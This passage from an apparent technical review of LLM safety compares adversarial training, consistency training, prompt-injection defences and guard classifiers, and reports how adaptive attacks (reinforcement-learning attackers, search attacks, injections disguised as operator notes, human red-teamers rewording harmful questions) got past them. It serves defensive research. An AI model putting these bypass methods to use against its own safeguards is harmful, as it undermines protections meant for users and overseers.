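Training the model to match its own answers nearly eliminated successful attacks on ClearHarm, but the model also refused many more harmless requests. Those requests all resemble harmful ones, so the increase in refusals would be smaller in everyday use. The two sets of harmless requests were also small (86 and 105). Irpan and colleagues did not try to limit wrong refusals, and they expect that adding harmless examples to the training data would reduce them. The past-tense experiment supports this, because wrong refusals fell when ordinary conversations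 made up a larger share of the training data.

Protection varied between models. On Gemma 3 27B, an open model, attack success on ClearHarm fell from 76.4% to 11.0%, and the share of XSTest requests answered did not change. On the smaller Gemma 3 4B, attack success fell only from 88.8% to 33.7%.

These results come from a static test and combine kinds of jailbreak that the model had trained on with kinds that it had not, so a low overall rate could hide a much higher rate on the unfamiliar kinds. No one searched for new wrappings that would work on the retrained models.

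### Fresh answers during training

Consistency training normally fixes its target answers before training starts. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, replaced them with answers that the model writes as it trains. At each step, the model answers the wrapped request $x'$. A frozen copy of the original model, which receives the plain request $x$, then scores that answer one token at a time. For token $y_t$, the training signal is

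$$\delta_t = \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x') - \log p_{\theta_0}(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x),$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far. Suppose the model, having received a role-play request, starts to comply and gives the next word a probability of 0.5. If the frozen copy gives that word a probability of 0.005, then $\delta_t = \ln 100 \approx 4.6$, and training makes the word less likely. The model thus gets corrections on the mistakes it currently makes, whereas fixed targets show it only a finished refusal.

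Only the answers are fresh. The wrapped requests stay the same throughout, so this is not online adversarial training.

Han and colleagues trained three small open models on 100 harmful requests wrapped in role-play and tested them on 100 other requests. They also built an adaptive attacker, which few studies of augmentation do. They used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter language model against each defended model separately, rewarding it when the defended model gave a harmful answer. They trained the attacker on 15 of the test requests and then gave it up to 40 attempts at each of 83 others. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

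| Model | Test | No defence | Fixed answers | Fresh answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Static | 31.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Adaptive | 95% | 16.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Static | 37.8% | 4.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Adaptive | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Static | 36.2% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Adaptive | 94% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On Qwen3-4B, the two defences performed the same on the static test, but the adaptive attacker succeeded on about a sixth of the requests when training had used fixed answers. The paper's main text gives lower success rates for this attacker after fixed-answer training, about 12% and 4% on the two Qwen models. With 83 requests, the true rate could be about 4% even if the measured rate is zero.

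The near-zero rates are less impressive because the attacker started from examples of the role-play style that the defence had trained on. It improved on those examples, so it may seldom have tried anything else. Past-tense requests, GCG strings and answer-guided questions might work better, but the study did not include them.

Both defences damaged some of the models. Training on fixed answers reduced gpt-oss-20b's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 90.6% to 6.8%, so the model had lost most of its abilities when it achieved its perfect record against the attacker. With fresh answers, it scored 88.4%. But Qwen3-8B fell from 80.8% to 59.2% even with fresh answers, so the degradation was not always minimal. The comparison between the methods is also uneven. Training on fixed answers used a learning rate ten times as high, which could account for some of the damage. It also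 took about 0.3 hours for all three models, compared with about 16 hours for fresh answers.

### Poor coverage and poor search

The failures so far may have happened because the training data lacked the kind of request the attacker used, or because it contained that kind but not the most damaging version. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) separate these two causes and try to fix both in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*.

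They start from the risk that a developer would like to minimise. Let $q$ be the distribution of requests $x$ and harmful answers $y$ in natural language. For each pair, an attacker may add a disturbance $\delta$ from an allowed set $\Delta$, and the robust loss is the worst result:

$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\big[\ell_{\text{rob}}(x,y;\theta)\big], \qquad \ell_{\text{rob}}(x,y;\theta) = \max_{\delta\in\Delta}\, \ell(x+\delta, y;\theta).$$

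Training falls short of this in two ways. It averages over a limited set of requests, giving $R_{\text{train}}$ instead of $R$, and its search may miss the worst disturbance, giving a lower value $R_{\text{found}}$. The total error is the sum of the two gaps:

$$R - R_{\text{found}} = \underbrace{(R - R_{\text{train}})}_{\text{poor coverage}} + \underbrace{(R_{\text{train}} - R_{\text{found}})}_{\text{poor search}}.$$

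A stronger search shrinks only the second gap. If no training request is in the past tense, searching harder around the present-tense requests may never produce a past-tense one. Hu and colleagues argue that adversarial training for language models has focused on search and neglected coverage.

They draw a matching distinction between attacks. Some prompts, including most of GCG's strings, exploit a quirk of one model and seldom work on others. Other prompts lead up to a harmful answer in a natural way, and these tend to work on many models because the models learn from much the same text. In tests on five other models, natural prompts that worked on Llama3-8B, a 2024 model from Meta, transferred much better than GCG's strings did.

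### The training objective

Hu and colleagues try to improve coverage by generating new requests with a diffusion language model. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it is good at answering requests, but a diffusion model can fill in missing text anywhere, so it can start from an answer and write requests that might lead to it.

Continuous adversarial training, a method from 2024, is used to improve the search. Like FreeLB++, it shifts the word vectors instead of substituting words, and it needs only 20 steps per example for Llama3-8B. The resulting vectors usually don't correspond to any real text.

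The full method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), combines the two:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim D_{\text{harm}},\; x\sim p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L_{\text{adv}}(x+\delta, y)\Big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{ret}}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

$$L_{\text{adv}}(x+\delta, y) = \log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta) - \log p_\theta(y_{\text{refusal}}\mid x+\delta).$$

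Here $D_{\text{harm}}$ is a set of harmful answers and $p_{\text{diff}}$ is the distribution of requests that the diffusion model generates for them. The loss $L_{\text{adv}}$ is high when the harmful answer is more likely than a refusal. The search raises this loss by moving the word vectors, and training then lowers it by changing the weights. The last term penalises the model for drifting from its original answers on a set of ordinary conversations, $D_{\text{ret}}$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this drift, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

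### What the bound guarantees

A theorem relates the risk on generated requests, $R_{\text{diff}}$, to the true risk $R$, which here averages only over harmful answers and the requests that lead to them. It makes two assumptions. The robust loss must always lie between $-M$ and $M$, and the diffusion model must be close to natural language in the sense that

$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\mathrm{TV}\big(q(\cdot\mid y),\, p_{\text{diff}}(\cdot\mid y)\big)\Big] \le \varepsilon.$$

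TV stands for total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of requests. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Under these assumptions,

$$|R(\theta) - R_{\text{diff}}(\theta)| \le 2M\varepsilon.$$

The proof compares, for a fixed harmful answer $y$, the average loss over natural requests with the average over generated ones. Turning one distribution into the other requires moving a share TV of the probability, which at most replaces a loss of $-M$ with a loss of $M$, so the averages differ by at most $2M \times \mathrm{TV}$. Averaging over $y$ bounds the difference between the two risks by $2M\varepsilon$. With $M = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, for example, the risks differ by at most 1.

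The bound is correct but gives little assurance against an attacker, because it compares two averages over requests. The loss takes the maximum over disturbances around each request, but the request itself is still drawn at random. Suppose one natural request in 10,000 uses an unusual framing that the diffusion model never produces. Omitting this framing adds at most 0.0001 to $\varepsilon$ and $0.0002M$ to the bound, but an attacker who knows about it can use it every time.

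The closeness assumption is also hard to check, because nobody can compute the distance between a diffusion model and natural language. In the experiments, the models were trained on a selected fraction of the generated requests, whose distribution differs from the one in the theorem. The bound is best read as a reason to expect better coverage to help, and the experiments are needed to measure how much it helps.

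### Which attacks each half stopped

Hu and colleagues trained Llama3-8B with the search alone, with the generated requests alone and with both, then ran five attacks on 100 harmful requests. The first two were GCG and PAIR, which work as before. The third made 1,000 random alterations of each request, like those Hughes and colleagues used, and the fourth sent the unaltered request 1,000 times. The fifth used requests written by a diffusion model. The "any attack" row counts a request as broken if at least one of the five attacks succeeded, and the last row gives the share of XSTest's harmless requests that the model answered.

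| | No defence | Search only | Generated requests only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 39% | 4% | 20% | 8% |
| PAIR | 30% | 13% | 13% | 8% |
| Random alterations | 99% | 0% | 88% | 0% |
| Plain request, repeated | 33% | 0% | 4% | 2% |
| Diffusion-written requests | 98% | 88% | 23% | 32% |
| Any attack | 100% | 88% | 88% | 36% |
| Harmless requests answered | 66.0% | 46.4% | 53.6% | 46.4% |

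Training with the search alone stopped random alterations completely, perhaps because scrambled letters and odd capitals shift the word vectors much as the search does, but it barely reduced the success of diffusion-written requests. Training on generated requests alone protected against diffusion-written requests but did little against random alterations. Each half of the training left 88% of requests open to some attack when used alone, while the two together left 36%, so they seem to repair different weaknesses, as the split of the error predicts.

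Results on a second model, Qwen2.5-14B, were similar. At least one attack succeeded on 93% of requests with search only and on 18% with both halves.

Most of the improvement from adding generated requests to the search depends on a single attack, the one that uses diffusion-written requests. The other four attacks alone would have broken between 13% and 17% of requests under search-only training and between 8% and 18% under the combined method, depending on how much their successes overlapped, so the two methods are indistinguishable on those attacks. The diffusion attack writes its requests with the same technique that produced the training data, which makes it a fair test of whether better coverage stops the kind of request it covers. It is weaker evidence about natural rewordings from another source, such as a person or a different model, and Hu and colleagues report no separate test on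 the past tense, one of the failures that motivated their work.

After training, the models refused many more harmless requests. Llama3-8B answered 66.0% of XSTest before training and 46.4% after it, whether or not the training included the generated requests. Qwen2.5-14B fell from 74.8% to 46.4%, compared with 54.4% when trained with search only. Scores on general knowledge hardly changed, so the drop came from more refusals rather than lost ability. A developer can tune the method to refuse less, but when the models answered nearly as many requests as before training, the method was only about as robust as earlier kinds of adversarial training.

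### How the generated requests were chosen

Producing the generated requests took a search, though they may look like simple paraphrases. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, the diffusion model wrote 1,000 candidate requests. Hu and colleagues ran the target model on all of them, had a judge score the answers, and kept the 16 requests that worked best for each behaviour. This took 100,000 runs of the target model to obtain 1,600 training requests, before the search over word vectors began. In the terms used for text classifiers, the method combines searched offline augmentation with an online search.

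The choice of candidates made a large difference. In a separate comparison of models matched for how many harmless requests they answered, training on the 16 most effective candidates per behaviour left the model safe against diffusion-written requests for 78% of behaviours, compared with 39% for the 16 least effective. Training on a single effective request per behaviour left it safe for 46%. These results fit the finding that nearly all plain paraphrases already fail on a well-trained model, because a model learns little from a request it would already refuse.

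Variety still helped among the effective requests. Increasing the number of distinct requests per behaviour from one to 16 cut the success rate of diffusion-written requests from 54% to 22%, while the share of harmless requests that the model answered stayed at around 40%.

The experiments do not include a random set of 16 candidates, which would be the closest match to cheap data augmentation. A random set would probably do better than the 16 least effective candidates and worse than the 16 most effective, but the gap between those two sets is wide.

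### Giving more weight to hard examples

A cheaper way to use an existing set of attacks is to make the hardest ones count for more. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, do this with a method called WARDEN, which they add to continuous adversarial training. It replaces the average loss over $n$ training examples with the worst average that an opponent could produce by changing the examples' weights within a limit. For a limit $\eta$ on the KL divergence from equal weights, the objective becomes

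$$\min_\theta\,\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\Big\{\lambda\eta + (\lambda+\kappa)\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n e^{\ell_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}\Big)\Big\},$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ after the search, $\kappa$ is a small constant that keeps training stable, and $\lambda$ is a number that the program adjusts during training. Example $i$ gets a weight proportional to $e^{\ell_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}$. Take four examples with losses 1, 1, 1 and 5. If $\lambda+\kappa = 10$, the hard example gets 33% of the weight, not far above an equal share. If $\lambda+\kappa = 1$, it gets 95%.

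The gains were largest where many attacks still worked after the original training. On Mistral-7B, WARDEN cut the average success rate of four attacks from 44.1% to 20.6% for one form of continuous training and from 10.0% to 5.6% for another. Some versions again refused too many harmless requests. On Llama3-8B, one cut attack success from 6.25% to zero but answered only 65% of simple harmless questions, down from 100%. The tests used only 40 harmful requests, so small differences mean little. Stronger reweighting stopped helping beyond a point, probably because training then concentrated on a few examples.

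Reweighting makes better use of the training set but adds nothing to it. The opponent in WARDEN's objective can move weight only among examples in that set, so any kind of request missing from it has zero weight at every setting. Zhang and colleagues therefore say that the method does not guarantee robustness to attacks very different from those in training.

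## Defences trained on fixed attacks, tested by adaptive attackers

Developers usually choose the attacks used to test their own defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues took twelve published defences for language models and adapted an attack to each one. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

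Three of the twelve defences trained the model itself on prepared examples, which makes them the closest to data augmentation. Four were separate classifiers that screened text for attacks. The remaining five added defensive instructions to the prompt or relied on a check meant to be hidden from the attacker.

### Four kinds of attack

Every attack repeated the same loop. It proposed some candidate texts, scored how close each one came to the goal, kept the best and used them to propose the next batch. The attacks differed mainly in where the candidates came from:

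- Gradients: this is GCG's method, which Nasr and colleagues consider unreliable on language models and used against a single defence.
- Reinforcement learning: an attacker model learns from rewards for texts that score well. It had 32 sessions of five attempts for each target.
- Search: one language model rewrites earlier candidates, and another rates each result from 1 to 10. The limit was 800 queries per scenario.
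- People: more than 500 participants entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

Automated attackers can learn to exploit the scoring rule instead of the defence, so Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand. AI agents now also help design attacks. In Jain, Hartmann and Li's benchmark *Adaptive Adversaries*, an autonomous attacker changes its approach after each reply.

### How the three defences made their training data

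Two of the trained defences, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, are meant to stop prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that a model reads for a user, such as an email or a web page. Both defences put this material in a separately marked part of the input and train the model to ignore any instructions there. According to *PIPETTE* (2026), a later paper on automated attacks, both used templated or hand-designed injections.

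Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, started from an ordinary set of instructions, many of which came with some data to work on. They built each training example in four steps:

1. Take an instruction and its data, such as a request for a recipe and the name of a dish.
2. Pick another instruction at random from the same set and insert it into the data. In 45% of examples it goes at the start and in 45% at the end. In the other 10% it follows a fake reply, as if the conversation had moved on.
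3. Run the original model on the input without the injection, and use its answer as the desirable one, $y^+$.
4. Run the original model on the inserted instruction alone, and use its answer as the undesirable one, $y^-$.

The inputs are cheap augmentation in all but name, since nobody checks whether the random injection would have worked. The training signal is richer, because the model learns from a wrong answer as well as a right one. If $x'$ is the input with the injection, $\theta_0$ the original weights and $\theta$ the current ones, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where

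$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x')}{p_{\theta_0}(y^+\mid x')} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x')}{p_{\theta_0}(y^-\mid x')}\right].$$

The margin $m$ grows as the desirable answer gains probability relative to the undesirable one, compared with the original model. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the original. This loss is called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

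The third defence, Circuit Breakers, is meant to stop jailbreaks. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained the model on harmful answers, often with the requests removed, instead of on attack prompts. Training changes the model's internal representation of these answers until it is at right angles to the original, which disrupts the model when it starts to write something similar. A second training set, made up of ordinary conversations and refusals, keeps other behaviour the same. Since the method doesn't depend on the wording of the request, its failures are only indirect evidence about training on reworded requests.

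### Static and adaptive results

Chen and colleagues tested the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model uses tools such as email and calendars to do office tasks. They reported that injections using a fixed attack template succeeded 1.9% of the time. Nasr and colleagues ran a search attack on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, and it succeeded 96% of the time.

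Zou and colleagues had tested Circuit Breakers more widely, with nine kinds of attack as well as plain requests. Across these ten tests on Llama-3-8B, the average success rate fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, and they described the method as robust to powerful unseen attacks. Nasr and colleagues reached a 100% success rate against it with reinforcement learning. There was already a sign of weakness in the original tests, where an attack that altered the vectors representing the prompt succeeded 9.6% of the time. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made a few simple changes to that kind of attack and also reached 100%, though the attack requires more access than typing text.

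*StruQ* (2024) claimed security against a wide class of human-written injections, including adaptive ones, but claimed only improved security against automated optimisation. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded in every case that Nasr and colleagues tried. Many of the successful texts were disguised as instructions from the system's operator.

The table shows adaptive success rates on AgentDojo, with the rate for an undefended model for comparison. Meta-SecAlign is a retrained version of Llama-3.3 70B, and the four classifiers protect Gemini 2.5 Pro. The queries column shows the median number of queries needed in scenarios where the search succeeded.

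| Model and defence | Fixed attack | Search attack | Queries | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B, none | 35% | 100% | 14 | 57% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, none | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| with Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| with PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| with PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| with Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |

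Meta-SecAlign prevented most of the fixed attack's successes. It lowered the search's success rate by four percentage points and made the attacker use two to three times as many queries. The defence did better against GCG. Chen and colleagues found that GCG succeeded 47.1% of the time against the defended model and 98.1% against the original. Fixed templates succeeded only 0.5% of the time against the defended model on the same test set. Chen and colleagues concede that Meta-SecAlign can't resist strong adaptive attacks.

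### Classifiers trained on known attacks

Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are versions of BERT trained on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks. Model Armor is a proprietary Google product. PIGuard blocked every fixed attack in the Gemini test but only 29% of the attacks found by search, and it nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. Many of the injections that got through looked like routine office notes. Nasr and colleagues argue that a classifier could block these only by flagging far more harmless text.

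They still see some use for such classifiers against unskilled attackers. The automated search received the classifier's confidence score after each attempt, which a real attacker might not. But people in the contest got past the classifiers without an automated search, producing hundreds of successful injections.

### People compared with automated search

Nasr and colleagues compared people with the search attack on the 29 scenarios that both had tried. At least one person succeeded on every scenario, while the search succeeded on 69% within 800 queries. However, many people worked on each scenario, and the search ran only once. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded on 75%, and the other two succeeded on fewer than the search did.

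The success rate across all attempts is harder to interpret. In one contest task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. PromptGuard seems unlikely to have made the model easier to attack. Participants differed in skill, and some may have resubmitted texts they knew worked. Whether anyone succeeded is a more useful measure for a defender.

### Why training on prepared attacks may have failed

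Nasr and colleagues explain the failures with a lesson from image classifiers. Training on weak attacks, or on attacks prepared in advance, doesn't generalise to an attacker who searches for new ones. In their view, only training that searches for new attacks against the current model has given meaningful robustness, and only within the space of attacks it searched.

The explanation fits the results for word substitutions, where online search beat every kind of prepared copy. But the twelve attacks don't test it directly, because none of the three trained defences searched for fresh attacks during training. Data Sentinel, one of the hidden-check defences, did train its detector on a worst-case objective, but the reinforcement-learning attack bypassed it every time. This could mean that the training searched too small a space, or that the method didn't work well.

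Nasr and colleagues also did not test a model trained with EDA or paraphrases. Meta-SecAlign had advantages those methods lack, including separately marked data and examples of wrong answers. If it gave so little protection against a search, simple rewording would probably do no better, but that is an inference from one kind of attack to another. Meta-SecAlign also changed several things at once, so its failure alone doesn't show whether the random injections or the way the model learned from them caused it.

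### Budgets, feedback and combined defences

One objection is that few real attackers have such resources. Nasr and colleagues reply that they were testing whether each defence works at all, and they did not measure how much money or computing time the attacks took. The objection is weak for Meta-SecAlign, where the median successful search took 37 queries. By comparison, Ivgi and Berant allowed 2,000 queries against a film-review classifier.

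The objection is stronger for Circuit Breakers and StruQ, because the reinforcement-learning attack scored candidates partly by the probability that the model gave to the desired answer, which many commercial services don't reveal. The attacker model also received the section of each paper that describes the defence. Nasr and colleagues justify this by Kerckhoffs' principle, which holds that a system should be secure even if the attacker knows how it works. Such knowledge helped the attacker in one of their tests, on a defence called MELON. MELON runs the model a second time with a different request and compares its actions. On Llama-3.3 70B, 76% of attacks succeeded when the attacker knew nothing about MELON, and 95% succeeded when the attacker had full knowledge of the method.

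A company would also combine several defences. Nasr and colleagues mainly tested single defences, but they also paired Meta-SecAlign with each of seven others. The search still succeeded 82% to 99% of the time with six of them, and 64% with PIGuard. They conclude that stacking filters doesn't solve the problem. They left out defences that limit what an agent may do, such as fixing its plan before it reads any untrusted text, because the attack would fail by design in most of the chosen scenarios. However, such limits also rule out many useful tasks.

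### Adversarial fine-tuning of Gemini

Google DeepMind tested a much richer training set in the same way. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company prepared Gemini 2.5. It ran automated attacks to find injections that made a model leak private data, and used these to generate many thousands more successful ones. It then placed the injections in varied conversations and paired each with a safe answer that completed the user's original task. Further training used reinforcement learning.

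Injections made for Gemini 2.0, tested in 1,799 prompts, succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The researchers then ran three attacks from scratch against each model. Two, TAP and actor–critic, write natural language, and the third, beam search, builds strings of random tokens. Training had included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
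|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor–critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Each figure is the share of test conversations in which the best single injection extracted the data, so the same injection had to work in many conversations. The average over the six tests fell from 89% to 42%, an improvement even against new attacks. Nearly all of the protection against random tokens carried over to the new tool, but almost none of the protection against TAP did. Shi and colleagues say that testing only on the old injections would have led them to overestimate Gemini 2.5's robustness.

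The comparison has two weaknesses. The models differ in more than this training, and Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater ability to follow instructions offset some of the training's benefit. They also used the same three attack methods to make the training data and to test the model, so its resistance to other methods is unknown. Nasr and colleagues did not measure cost, but Shi and colleagues estimate that a highly successful injection against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10 to make.

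Shi and colleagues also found that combining the training with a warning helped a great deal. The warning, placed after the untrusted text, told the model not to reveal private information. In the calendar test, TAP succeeded 94.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5 alone, 6.2% against Gemini 2.5 with the warning, and 10.8% against Gemini 2.0 with the warning. Most of the protection therefore came from the warning rather than the training. They caution that the warning probably suits this simple test, and that it could stop a user from sharing private information on purpose.

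### Retests in 2026

Two papers from 2026 let us separate the choice of training examples from the way a model learns from them. In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) kept the simple injections but varied the training signal. They trained three copies of Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, on about 19,000 examples built from the same instructions. The first copy was trained with Meta-SecAlign's preference loss, the second with a single score for each whole answer, and the third, SecOPD, with the same token-by-token signal as Han and colleagues' fresh-answer training.

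They then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker, called PISmith, against each model and gave it ten tries at each of 1,024 test examples. It succeeded on 94.0% of the examples against Meta-SecAlign, 61.2% against the model with one score per answer and 9.0% against SecOPD. SecOPD matched the undefended model's average performance on ordinary tasks. A weaker adaptive attack, which only fitted a template to the model's chat format, had succeeded 5.5% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, so even an adaptive attack can be far too weak to test a defence properly.

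This is the best result against an adaptive attacker for a defence trained on easily produced examples, and it suggests that training on prepared attacks can sometimes generalise. Random injections seem to have contained enough information for a model to learn from, and Meta-SecAlign's loss used it poorly. But Peng and colleagues ran the adaptive attack only on text tasks. For agents using tools, they ran a fixed attack, which succeeded 4.7% of the time against SecOPD, barely less than the 5.5% against Meta-SecAlign. They expect that stronger attacks may break SecOPD.

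*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) changes both the loss and the examples. The preference loss above compares the trained model with the original model on the injected input, where the original model already behaves badly. SecPO instead uses the original model's probabilities on the clean input $x$, replacing $p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x')$ with $p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)$. Suppose an injection multiplies the original model's odds of giving the undesirable answer by $e^{30}$, and $\beta = 0.1$. The SecPO margin is then 3 lower than the DPO margin. When the DPO margin reaches 3, the training signal from that example has dropped to 5% of its maximum under DPO, but is still at 50% under SecPO. SecPO therefore continues to train the model on the examples where injections did the most damage.

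They generated the examples by searching for injections while training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Before each update, an attacker model had up to 240 attempts per example to find an injection that worked on the current weights. With 19,157 examples, that is up to 4.6 million attempts, and training took 18 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors. They saved the injections and used them as a fixed training set for Qwen3.6-27B. The first four rows of the table are text tasks, and the last row reports a repeat of Nasr and colleagues' search on the same 80 AgentDojo scenarios.

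| Attack on Qwen3.6-27B | No defence | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO with saved attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 98.9% | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| Genetic search, 800 tries | 100% | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| TAP, 800 tries | 100% | 90.1% | 12.5% |
| PISmith, 10 tries | 98.1% | 94.0% | 1.8% |
| Genetic search on AgentDojo, 800 tries | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |

The two defences perform almost equally against fixed templates, but on AgentDojo the search attack succeeded in 63 of 80 scenarios against Meta-SecAlign and 7 against SecPO. SecPO's developers ran this test. However, Chawin Sitawarin, who built the search attack for Nasr and colleagues, also co-wrote *SecPO*, so a badly run attack probably doesn't explain SecPO's low number.

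Training on the saved injections protected a larger model that had not been used to produce them, even against attack methods absent from the training. Nasr and colleagues' claim about prepared attacks therefore looks too strong as a general rule. The content of the attacks seems to matter more than whether the search runs against the model being trained. Chen and colleagues estimate that using examples found by search cut the success rates of adaptive attacks by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5, depending on the attack, and that the new loss cut them by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6. Producing the examples still takes a lot of computation, but a developer who reuses them only needs to run ordinary training.

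Other papers, including *CoER* (2026) and *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), train an attacker and a defender with reinforcement learning. According to *PIPETTE*, it is now common to run automated attacks before release and train on the ones that succeed.

Prompt injection may also be easier to train against than jailbreaks. SecOPD and SecPO both rely on the system to mark which text is untrusted, so the model can follow one rule for every injection, however the attacker words it. A jailbreak arrives in the user's own message, which the model is supposed to obey unless the request is harmful. Chen et al. and Peng et al. both exclude jailbreaks from their claims.

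## Guard classifiers trained on generated variants

Nasr and colleagues got past small classifiers trained on collections of known attacks. Anthropic built much larger classifiers and used language models to write most of the attack examples in their training data. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which uses paraphrases, translations and other simple alterations on a large scale. The method is probably the strongest practical case for augmentation as a defence.

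### Written rules and generated examples

The system places two classifiers around a chatbot. One checks each request. The other checks the answer as the chatbot writes it, and can stop it partway through. Both are language models fine-tuned for this job, and the chatbot itself stays the same. The training data came from four steps:

1. Write the rules. A document called a constitution lists kinds of harmful content, such as help with buying restricted chemicals, and kinds of harmless content, such as school chemistry.
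2. Generate examples. A model without safety training writes requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. A second model filters out accidental refusals.
3. Augment them. Language models and simple programs translate and paraphrase the examples, vary the chatbot's standing instructions, and wrap requests in known jailbreak styles. Some examples combine several of these changes.
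4. Add other data. For the first version of the system, a model also wrote new attacks from descriptions of known techniques. Harmless text collected by contractors teaches the classifiers what to let through.

Step 3 keeps the label fixed, as EDA does, but covers a far wider range of changes. As described, it doesn't search for variants that the current classifier gets wrong. The developers did some of that searching by hand, updating the system when their own tests exposed a weakness.

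The answer classifier has to judge an answer before it is finished. If $y$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and $t_{1:k}$ is its first $k$ tokens, the training loss is

$$\lambda\, L_{\text{next token}} \;+\; \sum_{k=1}^{T} L\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:k})\big).$$

The sum penalises a wrong prediction at every point in the answer. The first term, weighted by $\lambda$, is the usual next-word prediction loss and keeps the classifier close to an ordinary language model. During training, $p$ gradually shifts from the score at the current token to the highest score so far, because the system can't undo a decision to stop.

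### The red-teaming contest

Sharma and colleagues wanted to prevent universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get a model to answer nearly all questions in a dangerous field in detail. They invited 405 people to attack a first version of the system and offered up to $15,000 for answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 actively took part. They knew how the system worked, and for most of the contest they could submit a second time after learning which answers had counted. They spent an estimated total of 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

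None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. Nine answered more than six questions at that level. The most successful participant answered six questions in full detail across all their reports.

This is much better evidence than a static test because the participants could adapt to the system. But this version refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot site, and a filter that strict is far easier to make robust. The contest also paid for answers with only half the detail, so participants had little reason to push further.

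The highest-scoring reports mostly relied on rewording questions until they looked harmless, or on drawing out long answers that collected points from the automatic grader. Sharma and colleagues argue that many of these answers would have been of little use, so the participants had mainly beaten the grader. A later replay of some of the contest's prompts supports this. The prompts succeeded only 16% of the time on a model with no safety training, which suggests that many rewordings had lost the harmful question. They succeeded 14% of the time on the ordinary safety-trained model, 2% with the request classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers.

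Anthropic also opened a version of the system to the public in February 2025, with eight questions to get through. The company reported that four participants got through all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

Partial protection can still matter for a long task. In a simplified model, Sharma and colleagues assume that someone following detailed instructions completes each step 95% of the time, and that half the detail lowers this to 50%. If an attacker gets full detail on 60% of the steps and half detail on the rest, the average success rate per step is $0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 77\%$. Over 50 steps, the chance of finishing falls from about 8% with full detail on every step to about 2 in a million. This probably exaggerates the benefit, because a real attacker could repeat a failed step or ask about it again.

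### A version with few refusals

Sharma and colleagues then trained smaller classifiers on a constitution limited to chemical weapons, with more categories of harmless content and more kinds of augmentation. They tested these on 5,681 jailbreak attempts built from techniques and alterations that the augmentation had not used. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time against the chatbot alone and less than 5% of the time with the classifiers added.

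The new version refused only 0.38 percentage points more ordinary traffic than the chatbot alone and added 23.7% to the cost of running it. The classifiers interfered more with chemistry, blocking a further 3.4% of chemistry conversations and wrongly flagging 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems.

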